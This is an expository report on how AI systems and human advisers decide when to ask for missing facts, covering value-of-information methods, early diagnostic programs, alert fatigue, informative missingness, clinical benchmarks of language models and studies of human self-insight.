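Score of question q for post p = Σₐ P(a | p, q) U(p + a)

In this formula, *a* is an answer and U(p + a) measures how complete the post would be with that answer added. The formula doesn't subtract the value of proceeding without an answer. Subtracting it would lower the score of every question about a post by the same amount, so their ranking wouldn't change, but without it the score can't show whether to ask anything at all. Making a post more complete also doesn't necessarily change the advice it would get.

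Rao and Daumé compared the program's choices with those of technical experts on 500 posts, and it ranked questions better than simpler methods did. But the experts seldom agreed on the single best question. Their agreement was 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed much more on which questions were reasonable, at 0.58. A test that accepts only one right question would mark many sensible ones as wrong.

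### How a language model can estimate the value

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have a language model estimate every part of the formula while it talks to the user, with no extra training. Medical diagnosis, one of their tasks, shows how it works:

1. The model reads the conversation and gives a probability to each of 15 diseases.
2. It proposes a few yes-or-no questions.
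3. For each question, it predicts how a patient with each disease would reply. Weighting these replies by the disease probabilities gives the overall chance of a yes or a no.
4. It adds each imagined reply to the conversation and estimates the disease probabilities again. The best diagnosis under the new probabilities gives the expected utility after that reply.
5. A program averages these utilities over the replies, then subtracts the expected utility of deciding now and a fixed cost for asking. If the best question still has a positive value, the assistant asks it and the process starts again. Otherwise the assistant gives its diagnosis.

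Dong and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old, on four tasks: diagnosis, guessing an animal from a list of 100, predicting which of three flights a user would prefer, and shopping online from requests with details removed. They gave 1 point for a correct animal and 10 for a correct diagnosis to see whether the method led the models to ask more questions when more was at stake.

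A published pair of conversations, an animal guessing game and a medical diagnosis, compares the value-of-information method with a rival that asks questions until the model reports 90% confidence. Each question carried a penalty of 0.05. In the animal game, the value-of-information method stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca, though the model was only 55% confident. The rival needed 17 questions to reach the same guess. In the diagnosis, the rival stopped after nine questions with the wrong answer, irritable bowel syndrome. The value-of-information method calculated that another question was still worth 0.70, continued to the thirteenth and changed its diagnosis to constipation.

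The overall results are good but less decisive. GPT-4.1's combined score for the two guessing tasks works out as ten animal games plus one diagnosis, with a maximum of 20. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, the method scored 14.14 and the best confidence rule 11.49, but a fixed schedule of up to 20 questions scored 14.40. With a penalty of 0.05, the method scored 9.07 and the best fixed schedule, now ten questions, scored 8.30. The method's practical advantage is that nobody had to find the right number of questions for each penalty.

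The method did badly when the penalty for asking a question was high. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it beat the best alternative by 1.36 points at a penalty of 0.05, but trailed by 0.90 at a penalty of 0.10. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while asking nothing scored 0. Accurate estimates should not produce such a loss on average, because the assistant can always stop before the first question. The model seems to have overestimated how much its questions would help.

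Its probabilities are a likely cause. Dong and colleagues found that the models' confidence matched their accuracy reasonably well for animals but less well for diseases. Health advice is more like the diagnosis task, and a user seeking it may not be able to tell that the estimate is wrong.

### Adding corrections and open-ended requests

A list of 15 diseases works for a test, but real requests for advice don't come with one. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues instead have the model write five guesses, in ordinary language, about what the user might mean. The model scores how well each guess fits the conversation, drafts an answer and rates how well that answer would serve the user under each guess. It then simulates how the user would reply to several possible questions and estimates how much the answer would improve.

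The penalty for a question depends on its length and the length of the reply. The user sets how many words they are willing to read and write per message, and only words beyond that limit add to the penalty.

Their method also accounts for the possibility that the user will correct a poor answer. If someone asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, the assistant can name the actor from the 1947 film, and the user can reply that they meant the remake. Answering first then provides much the same information as asking, and often saves a turn. The method therefore compares the value of asking with the value of answering first, including the corrections that may follow.

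In tests on ambiguous factual questions with simulated users, the method asked fewer questions when users could correct its first answer. With a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and the most generous word limits, it asked 5.6 questions on average when its first answer was final. When users could correct that answer, it asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections. A version that used information gain instead asked 9.1 questions when its first answer was final, and 8.5 when users could correct it, with 1.7 corrections.

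Relying on the user to correct the assistant is riskier when the user doesn't know that a fact missing from the request matters. The film fan can see at once that the assistant has named the wrong actor, but the person on warfarin who reads "Yes, ibuprofen is a reasonable choice" has no reason to object and may find out about the mistake only after taking the tablets.

The comparison with information gain is a fair test of the theory because both versions used the same guesses and prompts. When the first answer was final, the value-of-information version scored 0.553 out of 1 for correctness at best, and the information-gain version scored 0.540. Answering at once scored 0.495. The difference between the two versions is small, and the clearer benefit of using value of information was that it asked fewer questions. With GPT-5.4-mini, information gain and a related rule scored nearly as well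 but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. A simpler approach sampled 20 responses from the small model at each turn and picked the best. It scored 0.564 but used more than three times as much text.

The method did better on a simulated cooking task, in which the user had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk. When given examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences. A model trained specifically to ask about preferences satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions.

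When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did some reasoning and answered without asking anything, it unexpectedly scored higher than all the methods that asked questions. Its reply to the Santa question named actors from five versions of the story, three of them made for television, so it was likely to include the one the user wanted. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that their scoring didn't penalise length. Even so, the result supports the idea behind a missing-context disclosure, which also covers several possibilities in one reply, though a good disclosure would include only those that change the advice.

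### Where the calculation can go wrong

The formula is exact, but for most advice its inputs are guesses. Dong and colleagues chose the 1 and the 10 themselves. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use the same model to generate the user's possible intentions, weight them and rate its own answers, so one error could affect every step. The tasks in *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) are mathematical optimisation problems, so a solver can compute exactly how much each missing fact changes the best decision, but no such solver exists for advice about back pain.

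The fact's value depends on the guessed utilities. If the utility of ibuprofen with a blood thinner were −30 instead of −90, the fact would be worth 1.08. If it were −900, the fact would be worth 3.88, only 1.00 more than in the original example, because the assistant should then recommend paracetamol to anyone it knew nothing about. The value changes a good deal but stays well above zero, while the value of knowing about capsules stays at zero. Rough numbers are therefore enough to separate facts that matter from facts that don't, but not to reliably rank two facts with similar values.

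Comparisons between different decisions need even more care. A score of 3 for a painkiller means the same as a score of 3 for a mortgage only if both are on a common scale. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* advises against using gains in expected utility for such comparisons when people's attitudes to risk matter.

Both methods also look only one question ahead, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge is short-sighted. In the example with two conditions, such a method would calculate that each question was worth 0 and ask neither. A better plan would be to ask about one condition and then, only if it is present, about the other, which takes 1.5 questions on average. With a penalty of 0.5 per question, this plan gains 1.25 and loses 0.75, so the method would miss a net benefit of 0.5. Planning further ahead would fix this, but the number of imagined conversations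 grows quickly with each extra question.

The hardest problem is a fact that nobody thought to list. A commenter quoted in *Value of Information Four Examples*, who studied operations research, says this kind of analysis usually assumes a "small world", in which the model of the problem is complete. The commenter adds that for a choice such as a career, listing the options is probably harder than picking one. Rao and Daumé partly avoided the problem by borrowing questions that people had asked about similar posts, and a medicine's leaflet could serve the same purpose for drugs. A language model that makes its own list has no such source, and if that list omits blood thinners, the model will calculate that ibuprofen has an expected utility of 10 and that nothing is worth asking.

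## What has medicine learned about deciding with incomplete facts?

Doctors often have to choose between treating a patient now and finding out more first. Since the 1960s, researchers have built computer programs to help with that choice and worked out when another test is worth doing. Language models can usually state the medical rules involved, but in recent tests they often filled in missing facts with likely values and answered as if those values had been given.

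### Programs that chose the next test

Early diagnostic programs, such as Homer Warner's for congenital heart disease, needed all of a patient's findings before they began. Gorry and Barnett's *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer* (1968) described a program that started with only a few. Before requesting more, it weighed the risk of diagnosing immediately against the cost of further tests and the value of the evidence they could provide.

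*Problem-Solving Strategies in a System for Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Gorry, 1967) explains the method. The doctor first gives the program a list of diseases, the probability of each sign in each disease, the cost of each test and the cost of each possible misdiagnosis. The program then calculates the value of information, using costs in place of utilities. After each new finding, it requests the test with the lowest expected total cost, or gives a diagnosis if no test has a lower expected total cost than stopping.

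Some misdiagnoses can do more harm than others. Borst (1999), in a commentary also called *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer*, gives an example that assigns a loss of 1,000,000 to mistaking a malignant tumour for a benign one and a loss of 100,000 to the opposite mistake. The program also factored in how serious each disease was when ranking what to investigate first, so it could set aside several signs of a common cold to follow up a single sign associated with cancer.

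*Computer-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making Project* (Gorry, 1972) reproduces a session with a diagnostic program about a 65-year-old with a suspected heart defect. When the user asked what else it needed to know, the program requested the state of the blood vessels at the root of the lungs. The user didn't have that information, so the program asked about a heart murmur instead. The probability of one defect rose from 3% to 43% after two answers and to 71% after a third. The next finding was also unavailable, and the program recommended that diagnosis, although another defect still had a probability of 23%.

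The program could name the next finding to collect, but in this session it didn't explain how each possible result would change the diagnosis. A missing-context disclosure would have included that explanation, which would have helped a doctor who couldn't get the finding until the next day.

The program diagnosed nine types of bone tumour and 35 congenital heart diseases about as well as experts did. Gorry points out that the diagnostic tests in both areas were so cheap that their number and order hardly mattered. Acute kidney failure was a harder trial because the tests can harm the patient. The program covered 15 diseases in that trial, using probabilities supplied by a kidney specialist. To obtain the utilities, the researchers had the specialist choose repeatedly between a certain outcome and a gamble. The program matched specialists' decisions in over 90% of cases.

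Gorry nevertheless considered these evaluations "strongly biased in favor of the program", because they used only a few diseases, all rigidly defined. Some of the program's failures involved facts it could not take into account. For example, blood in the urine is an important sign in kidney failure, but a patient with a urinary catheter will generally have it whatever the disease. Each problem was easy to fix once someone had noticed it, but nobody could tell how many more there were. Gorry also found that the specialists could state in advance only part of what they knew. Much of the rest emerged when they saw the program or its designer make a mistake.

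The program was also weak on rare diseases. Borst reanalysed the 1968 results and found that it gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 0.69 for diseases with more than ten cases, but only 0.26 for those with ten or fewer. This could be chance, or the program may have had poorer information about rare diseases. An assistant that estimates the value of missing facts could have the same difficulty, since the facts people most need to hear about are often uncommon.

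David Heckerman, Eric Horvitz and Bharat Nathwani applied decision theory to a larger problem in the 1980s. Their program, Pathfinder, helped pathologists distinguish more than 60 lymph node diseases by suggesting which tissue feature to look for next, based on the value of observing it. Gorry, by contrast, had concluded that decision analysis worked well only for small, well-defined choices. He wanted a future program to make suggestions and state "the assumptions on which its suggestions are based", which is close to what a disclosure does.

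### When to treat, test or wait

In 1980, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a simpler method in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*. It requires only an estimate of how likely the patient is to have one disease, not a program. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing if that probability is below a lower threshold, and treat without testing if it is above a higher one. A test is worthwhile only between the two thresholds.

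The thresholds come from comparing the three options. Let *p* be the probability of disease, B the benefit of treating someone who has it and H the harm of treating someone who doesn't. The test is positive in a share *s* of people with the disease and a share *f* of people without it, and it costs *c* in money, discomfort or risk. If withholding treatment counts as zero, the expected utilities are:

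Withhold = 0

Treat = pB − (1 − p)H

Test, and treat if positive = psB − (1 − p)fH − c

Setting the third expression equal to the first gives the lower threshold, and setting it equal to the second gives the upper one:

Lower threshold = (fH + c) / (sB + fH)

Upper threshold = ((1 − f)H − c) / ((1 − s)B + (1 − f)H)

Suppose treatment has a benefit of 20 for people with the disease and a harm of 5 for people without it. The test detects 90% of cases, gives a false positive in 10% of healthy people and has a burden of 0.5. The lower threshold is then 1 / 18.5, or 5.4%, and the upper threshold is 4 / 6.5, or 61.5%.

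| Probability of disease | Withhold | Treat | Test first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | −4.25 | −0.45 | Withhold |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 2.70 | Test |
| 50% | 0 | 7.50 | 8.25 | Test |
| 80% | 0 | 15.00 | 13.80 | Treat |

The test is most valuable at 20%, where treating and withholding are equally good. The two thresholds would meet if the test cost 3.2, and above that it would never be worth doing.

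Even if the test were free (*c* = 0), the thresholds would move only to 2.7% and 69.2%, because the test sometimes gives the wrong result. If the probability of disease is 1%, for example, a positive result would raise it to about 8%. Treatment becomes worthwhile only at 20%, so the doctor shouldn't treat the patient, whether the result is positive or negative.

A clarifying question is a kind of test, and it usually takes much less time and effort than a blood sample, so it is worth asking over a wide range of probabilities. That range still has limits when the user might misunderstand the question. In the ibuprofen example, asking took no effort and the answer was reliable, so the only threshold was the probability at which the better choice changed from one drug to the other.

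Borst recommends that doctors ask themselves, before ordering a test, whether a positive result would change the treatment, whether a negative one would, and how far the result could mislead them. An assistant could apply the same checks before asking the user a question.

### Why doctors ignore so many alerts

Many hospital systems now warn doctors about possible problems as they enter prescriptions. Some early alerts were popular. Borst describes one system that prompted doctors when an order for a blood transfusion didn't meet accepted criteria, and another that suggested adjusting an HIV drug when a patient's white blood cell count fell. These systems often had only a few rules and worked inside the software that doctors already used.

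Later systems produced many more warnings, but doctors often dismissed them. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. The likely cause is what researchers call alert fatigue, in which people who see many unhelpful warnings stop paying attention to the useful ones too.

Overriding an alert can be the right decision. Nanji and colleagues reported in 2014 that outpatient clinicians overrode about half of the alerts they received, and that reviewers judged about half of a sample of those overrides to be appropriate. For example, a doctor who overrode a drug interaction alert may have known that the patient had taken both drugs together for years without trouble. In such cases the alert was the mistake, because it interrupted the doctor over something that shouldn't have changed the prescription.

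An assistant that flags every gap in a request could cause the same problem. In the ibuprofen example, a disclosure about blood thinners was worth 2.88 if everyone acted on it. Suppose the assistant adds nine minor cautions worth 0.05 each, and the longer reply halves the share of people who take any of it in. The total value falls from 2.88 to (2.88 + 0.45) / 2, or about 1.67, even though each caution is true and useful by itself.

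The override rates don't apply directly to AI assistants. A hospital alert interrupts a professional who sees dozens of them and often has more information about the patient than the computer does. A person asking about back pain may see one caution and have less information than the assistant about drug interactions, although they know more about their own tablets. Still, a warning uses some of the reader's attention, so it should add more value than it takes away from other warnings.

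### What an unordered test suggests

A gap in a patient's record can itself be evidence, which the threshold calculation ignores. In intensive care, doctors usually measure the gases in arterial blood only when they suspect serious breathing trouble, because the test is invasive. If a patient's record has no blood gas measurement, the doctors probably weren't worried about the patient's breathing. Statisticians call this informative missingness. A gap is informative if, among patients with the same recorded results, those with the gap have different outcomes from those without it.

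Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025), in *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness*, examined whether language models use such gaps. They gave models laboratory results from the first 48 hours for 500 patients admitted to a coronary care unit as emergencies, and asked them to estimate each patient's risk of dying in hospital. One version of the prompt left out tests that nobody had done, and another listed them as "Not measured". A third added an instruction to consider whether the gaps might be informative, and a fourth added an explanation of what they meant, for example that doctors may omit a test because a patient is stable.

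The researchers scored the estimates by log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% for every patient would score 0.693. They tested four sizes of Qwen-3, an old family of open models.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Missing tests left out | Listed as "Not measured" | Told to consider the gaps | Told what the gaps mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
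| 4 | 1.069 | 1.047 | 0.878 | 0.836 |
| 8 | 0.618 | 0.633 | 0.609 | 0.507 |
| 14 | 0.533 | 0.534 | 0.568 | 0.426 |
| 32 | 0.595 | 0.572 | 0.644 | 0.489 |

Listing the missing tests made little difference. Telling the models to consider the gaps helped the smallest model but made the two largest worse. Only explaining what the gaps meant helped all four. Some of that improvement may have come from lower estimates of every patient's risk of death, which would improve the scores if most patients survived. Even so, the models didn't infer on their own what an experienced doctor would from an unordered test.

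Kobayashi and colleagues note that a patient may enter only part of a blood test because of how much medicine they know, in which case the omission reveals nothing about their health. Similarly, someone who doesn't mention a blood thinner when asking for advice may not take one, or may not realise that it matters.

How much an assistant can infer from this silence depends on how often people mention the fact when it applies to them. Suppose 3% of people who ask about ibuprofen take a blood thinner. If nine in ten of those taking one would mention it without being asked, only about 0.3% of the people who don't mention one are taking it. With the utilities used earlier, the fact is worth about 0.3. If only one in three would mention it, the share is about 2% and the fact is worth 1.9. A disclosure is therefore most useful for facts that people don't know are relevant, because people are least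 likely to volunteer those facts.

### When a missing item cannot matter

Doctors use scoring systems to turn a list of findings into a decision. The CHADS₂ score, for example, estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for a previous stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a brief stroke-like episode). A total of two or more indicates high risk.

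Because the rules are exact, anyone can check whether a missing item could change the result. Assuming every missing item scores zero gives the lowest possible total, and assuming each scores its maximum gives the highest. If both totals are on the same side of the threshold, the case is determinable.

Suppose a 65-year-old man with atrial fibrillation has had a stroke, and his notes don't mention heart failure, high blood pressure or diabetes. The stroke gives him two points and his age none, so his risk score is between 2 and 5, and he is at high risk whatever the missing facts are. If the notes didn't mention a stroke either, his score could be from 0 to 5, and his risk level couldn't be determined.

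The second case also shows which missing facts to name. A previous stroke alone would make his risk high. Diabetes alone would not, but diabetes and heart failure together would. A complete disclosure would read, "His risk is high if he has had a stroke or transient ischaemic attack, or if he has any two of heart failure, high blood pressure and diabetes." An assistant that tested one fact at a time, assuming the others were absent, would miss the combinations.

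Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *ClinDet-Bench*, used 16 such scoring systems to test whether language models can tell the two kinds of case apart. A physician wrote 94 short cases, of which 32 were complete, 30 were incomplete but determinable and 32 were undeterminable. For each case, a model had to say that the patient met a criterion, say that the patient didn't, or answer "Unable to determine".

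The researchers first asked each of the eight models to explain the scoring systems, then tested it only on the ones it had explained correctly. On average, the models explained 88% of the systems correctly. They also answered nearly all of the complete cases correctly, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain their mistakes on incomplete cases.

The researchers tried three prompts. The plain one asked only for a judgement, and another told the model to think step by step. The cautious prompt kept that instruction, warned that mistakes would have terrible consequences, including prison for the user, and told the model to choose "Unable to determine" if it was unsure. The table gives the share of correct answers for the plain and cautious prompts.

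| Model | Determinable, plain | Undeterminable, plain | Determinable, cautious | Undeterminable, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 11% | 85% | 57% |
| o3-pro | 97% | 34% | 97% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 57% | 86% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 43% | 100% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 57% | 93% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 64% | 62% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89% | 32% | 89% | 43% |
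| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 62% | 72% | 69% |
| All eight combined | 89% | 44% | 86% | 64% |

With the plain prompt, the models gave a definite answer to more than half of the undeterminable cases. Thinking step by step raised their combined accuracy on these cases from 44% to 55%, and the cautious prompt raised it to 64%.

Across the 24 combinations of model and prompt that Watanabe and colleagues tested, those that did better on undeterminable cases tended to do worse on determinable ones, with a correlation of −0.45. They conclude that making models less hasty inevitably makes them hold back more often when they could have answered, but the results for individual models don't support this. When the prompt changed from plain to cautious, all eight models improved on undeterminable cases, and only Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 did worse on determinable ones. Each percentage rests on about 20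 to 30 cases, so small changes mean little, but the trade-off isn't inevitable if six of the eight models avoided it.

Asking the models to check their own answers in a separate session didn't help. For example, GPT-4o approved all 30 of its answers to undeterminable cases under the plain prompt, though only 17 were right.

### Assuming the likely value

The physician examined the 125 wrong answers that the models gave when thinking step by step. In 102, the model had assumed a plausible value for a missing item and based its answer on that. In another 18, it had treated any gap as a reason not to decide, or had chosen the more serious category as a precaution. The remaining five had other causes.

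Gemini 3 Pro made the first kind of mistake with a 46-year-old man who had acute pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas. The severity score has eight items, and three or more points count as severe. The man scored zero on the four items reported in the case, and the other four, all blood tests, were missing. The model listed the missing tests and noted that at least three would have to be abnormal to meet the criterion. It then concluded that the criterion was not met, because the available results were reassuring.

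GPT-5.2 made the opposite mistake with a newborn's Apgar score, which rates a baby's condition soon after birth. The four reported items totaled 7, and the missing one, muscle tone, could add 0 to 2 points. Every possible total counted as normal, but the model answered that it couldn't determine the result because one item was missing.

The Apgar answer is a failure to check the range. The pancreatitis answer is harder to judge, because three abnormal results out of four may be unlikely in that patient. A doctor might reasonably act on that probability if the tests were unavailable. ClinDet-Bench counts a case as undeterminable if any combination of missing values would change the result, however unlikely that combination is. A value-of-information calculation would give unlikely combinations less weight.

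Informative missingness further complicates the standard. A doctor may leave diabetes out of a real hospital note because the patient doesn't have it, so a reader who assumes it's absent will often be right. Watanabe and colleagues didn't test human doctors on the cases, since doctors who followed the rules could in theory score 100%, but it would be useful to know how many would also take an unmentioned stroke to mean no stroke.

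Still, the models often didn't use the third option, which fitted these cases. Someone who reads "Not met" can't tell that the answer depends on four blood tests that nobody has reported. Gemini 3 Pro had already worked out in its reasoning that the criterion would be met if at least three of the four came back abnormal, which is most of a useful disclosure. The models could only give one of three answers, so there was no way to give credit for that reasoning.

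### Deciding, asking or handing over

"Unable to determine" can mean that one more fact might let the doctor settle the question, or that the case might need someone with more expertise. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) separated these situations by letting models diagnose the patient, ask for more information or pass the case to a clinician. They used Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT 5.6 Terra (with extended reasoning turned off), which are newer than the models used in ClinDet-Bench.

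The researchers took 50 invented patients from a public dataset and revealed 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the evidence about each, making 200 situations. They didn't tell the models how much evidence remained. At least two of the three models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations.

| Model | Diagnosed | Asked | Passed to a clinician | Asked when all the evidence was visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
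| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65.0% | 16.5% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.0% | 33.5% | 1.5% | 6% |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% | 2% |

After the full record had been revealed, Qwen still asked for more information for 25 of the 50 patients, Gemini for three and GPT for one. These requests may have been reasonable, because the models didn't know that the record was complete, and a full record in this dataset may not be enough for a safe diagnosis. The dataset also has no correct answer for whether to diagnose, ask or hand over, so the table shows how the models tended to act but not which of them chose best.

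Yang and Wu also gave Qwen the same 200 situations with only two options, to diagnose or abstain. It made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones. When it could also ask for one extra fact or pass the case on, it ended with 78 correct and 30 wrong, which is 27 fewer correct diagnoses and only two fewer wrong ones. Part of that loss comes from the design of the test, because Qwen asked for a fact 25 times when nothing was left to reveal, and those cases ended without a diagnosis. In practice, the assistant could have learned that no more information was available and then given its best answer.

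The study's most relevant question for missing context is whether a model can choose a useful fact to ask for. After Qwen decided to ask, it picked a question from a list of those whose answers were still hidden. The researchers compared the outcome with that of a random pick from the same list. They could make this comparison only for Qwen, in 105 situations.

Qwen reached a correct diagnosis in 46 of the 105 situations with the fact it had chosen, compared with 40 with the random fact. The difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 percentage points worse to 14 points better, so the result is inconclusive. Qwen also gave a diagnosis more often after seeing its chosen fact (68% against 57%), though Yang and Wu treat this difference as inconclusive too. The diagnoses it gave were right about two-thirds of the time in both conditions.

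The random question matched Qwen's choice in 24 situations. In the other 81, if handing the case over ranks between a right and a wrong diagnosis, the fact Qwen chose led to a better outcome than the random one 16 times, a worse one 16 times and an equally good one 49 times. The researchers drew only one random question for each situation, and several would have made the comparison more reliable. Even a clear advantage would have shown only that Qwen could pick from a list of relevant questions, which is easier than thinking of the missing fact without one.

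## How well can people say which facts matter?

People can often say how much each fact on a list affects their choices, but they are worse at noticing an influence that nobody has pointed out. Psychologists have tested this self-knowledge since the 1960s, and forecasters have recently tried to score it. Their results show what to expect of a human adviser, and some of their methods would also work on AI models.

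### Comparing what people say with what they do

The usual test is called policy capturing. A researcher shows someone many cases, such as patients to diagnose or shares to assess, and fits a statistical model to the person's judgements. The simplest model is a linear regression:

Predicted rating = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each *x* is a fact about the case, such as a company's earnings. Each weight *b* is how much the rating changes when that fact rises by one unit and the others stay the same. The researcher then asks the person how heavily they weighed each fact and compares the two sets of weights.

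The comparison is difficult when facts tend to occur together. If every large house in a study is also expensive, a preference for large houses looks the same as a preference for expensive ones. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* notes that measures of a fact's importance often disagree in such cases, and recommends the raw weight *b*. With computers, researchers can avoid much of the problem by varying each fact independently.

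Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, used a modern version of the method. They asked 239 people to choose between three imaginary homes, 14 times over. The homes differed in commute, size, mortgage, schools, attractiveness and plot. From each person's choices, a program estimated the utility of every level of each attribute, and Cash and Oppenheimer turned these into weights:

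Weight of an attribute = 100 × (its highest utility − its lowest utility) / (the sum of these differences for all six attributes)

If the best commute has a utility 3 points higher than the worst, and the differences for all six attributes add up to 12, the commute has a weight of 25%. Participants also divided 100% among the attributes to show how much they thought each had influenced them.

On average, the stated and fitted weights had a correlation of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The stated weights predicted behaviour well, even though that correlation suggests modest insight. When participants made 14 new choices a day or two later, their earlier stated weights predicted 82% of them and their earlier fitted weights 84%, compared with a third for guessing. Participants' fitted weights also changed between the two sessions, with a correlation of only 0.47, which limits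 how closely any stated weights could match them.

### The case against self-knowledge

Earlier studies, which Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed in 1971, had been more discouraging. Most of the participants were clinical psychologists or stockbrokers, and every study that allowed a comparison found serious discrepancies between the weights people stated and the weights fitted to their judgments.

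Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When asked why they chose something, they look for a plausible cause and report that. In one demonstration, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned the pair's position, and almost all denied that it had affected them.

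People also named influences that had no effect. Students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, but some were given a version without a passage about a baby's messy crib. Of those who read the passage, 86% said it had increased the extract's emotional impact, but leaving it out made no detectable difference to that impact.

Even an accurate report may not come from self-knowledge. In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, participants judged a person on four qualities and reported how much various pieces of information had affected each judgement. Observers, who had only a brief description of that information, guessed what its effects would be. For intelligence, the participants' reports correlated with the true effects at 0.94, and the observers' guesses at 0.98. For likeability, sympathy and flexibility, the participants' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the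 observers did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were relying on the same common beliefs about what influences such judgements. They proposed that a report should count as self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

They explained the better results in Slovic and Lichtenstein's review in the same way. Nearly all the studies had found some agreement between the weights people stated and the weights fitted to their judgments. But psychologists and stockbrokers learn in training how to weigh the evidence, so they could have been repeating those rules. A model's warning about warfarin could likewise come from medical texts.

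### Later studies found more insight

The reply came quickly. John and Edwards (1978), in *Subjective Versus Statistical Importance Weights*, objected that newer research had not confirmed the poor results of the early studies. They taught students to price imaginary diamonds by a formula that the students never saw:

Price = 200 × cut + 50 × colour + 100 × clarity + 400 × carat + 500 + a random error

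In the first experiment, nine students estimated the prices of 100 diamonds, saw the correct price after each one, and then said how important each attribute was. Over the last 50 diamonds, prices calculated from a student's stated weights had a median correlation of 0.70 with that student's own estimates, compared with 0.80 for prices calculated from weights fitted to the estimates.

John and Edwards's two experiments had 17 participants in all, too few to support their claim of strong evidence that people are aware of their cognitive processes. In the first experiment, three of the nine students stated weights that didn't match how they had priced the diamonds. Imprecise weights can also produce high correlations, since giving all four attributes equal weight would have produced a correlation of 0.73 with the true prices.

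*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides much better evidence. About 240 people in each study made 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each described by nine attributes. Only 40% of people weighed all the attributes and added them up, although the team noted that earlier researchers had assumed everyone does. The rest took shortcuts, such as considering a single attribute. The team therefore estimated how each person made choices, as well as how much weight they gave each attribute.

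The average correlation between stated and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Excluding participants who relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, lowered the averages only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were less accurate about their method. Between 35% and 47% identified it correctly, compared with 17% expected by chance.

Morris and colleagues also ran the comparison that Nisbett and Wilson had called for. Observers saw all of another person's choices and earned more money for describing that person's weights accurately. Their average correlation was still 0.17 lower than the choosers' for homes and 0.25 lower for films. The result surprised decision scientists, 147 of whom had predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for the choosers in the studies of homes.

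These findings don't necessarily contradict the stockings experiment. Morris and colleagues told participants in advance to pay attention to how they made their choices, then gave them a list of attributes to rate. The shoppers had no reason to think about position until someone asked about it, and then it seemed an absurd reason to prefer one pair. Naming missing context is closer to the shoppers' task, because nobody supplies a list of the facts that might matter.

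Advisers may also ask about different facts from the ones they use. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 30 family doctors chose which information to look up before deciding whether to prescribe. Their choices matched what they said was important, but not what influenced their prescriptions. A clarifying question might likewise show what an assistant treats as relevant without showing that the answer would change its advice.

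### How interviewers draw out an expert's assumptions

Governments and companies often rely on expert judgement when they have little data. To get more than a first guess, they use structured interviews, known as expert elicitation. The interviewer defines precisely what quantity to estimate, so that experts don't answer different questions, and asks what evidence and assumptions each expert is using. Many protocols then ask for the lowest and highest plausible values before a best estimate. In the Delphi method, experts answer separately, read one another's anonymous reasons and revise their answers.

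The order matters because a number stated early can become an anchor. The expert may then look for reasons to defend it and give too narrow a range. People are often overconfident anyway. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found in 1977 that answers people gave with absolute certainty were wrong about 20% of the time. Asking why an answer might be wrong can reduce overconfidence, while asking only for supporting reasons tends not to. A reason against an estimate is often an assumption that might be false, so it can also point to a missing fact.

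Some protocols ask for an estimate before the reasons behind it. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held with 21 experts on AI and other threats to humanity and three superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. The interviewer first asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then for the main factors behind that estimate. The estimate came first because it was the baseline for measuring later changes.

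Interviewers did not accept a baseline with an assumption built in, such as "very probable, if we do nothing". They then asked for events, each at least 10% likely, that would most change the expert's forecast. They repeated the question for later dates, so the events formed a conditional tree leading to the final outcome. Experts could combine events with "and" or "or", which let them name facts that matter only together. Despite the 10% rule, experts tended to suggest dramatic, improbable events over likelier, less dramatic ones.

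### Scoring a question by how much it would change a forecast

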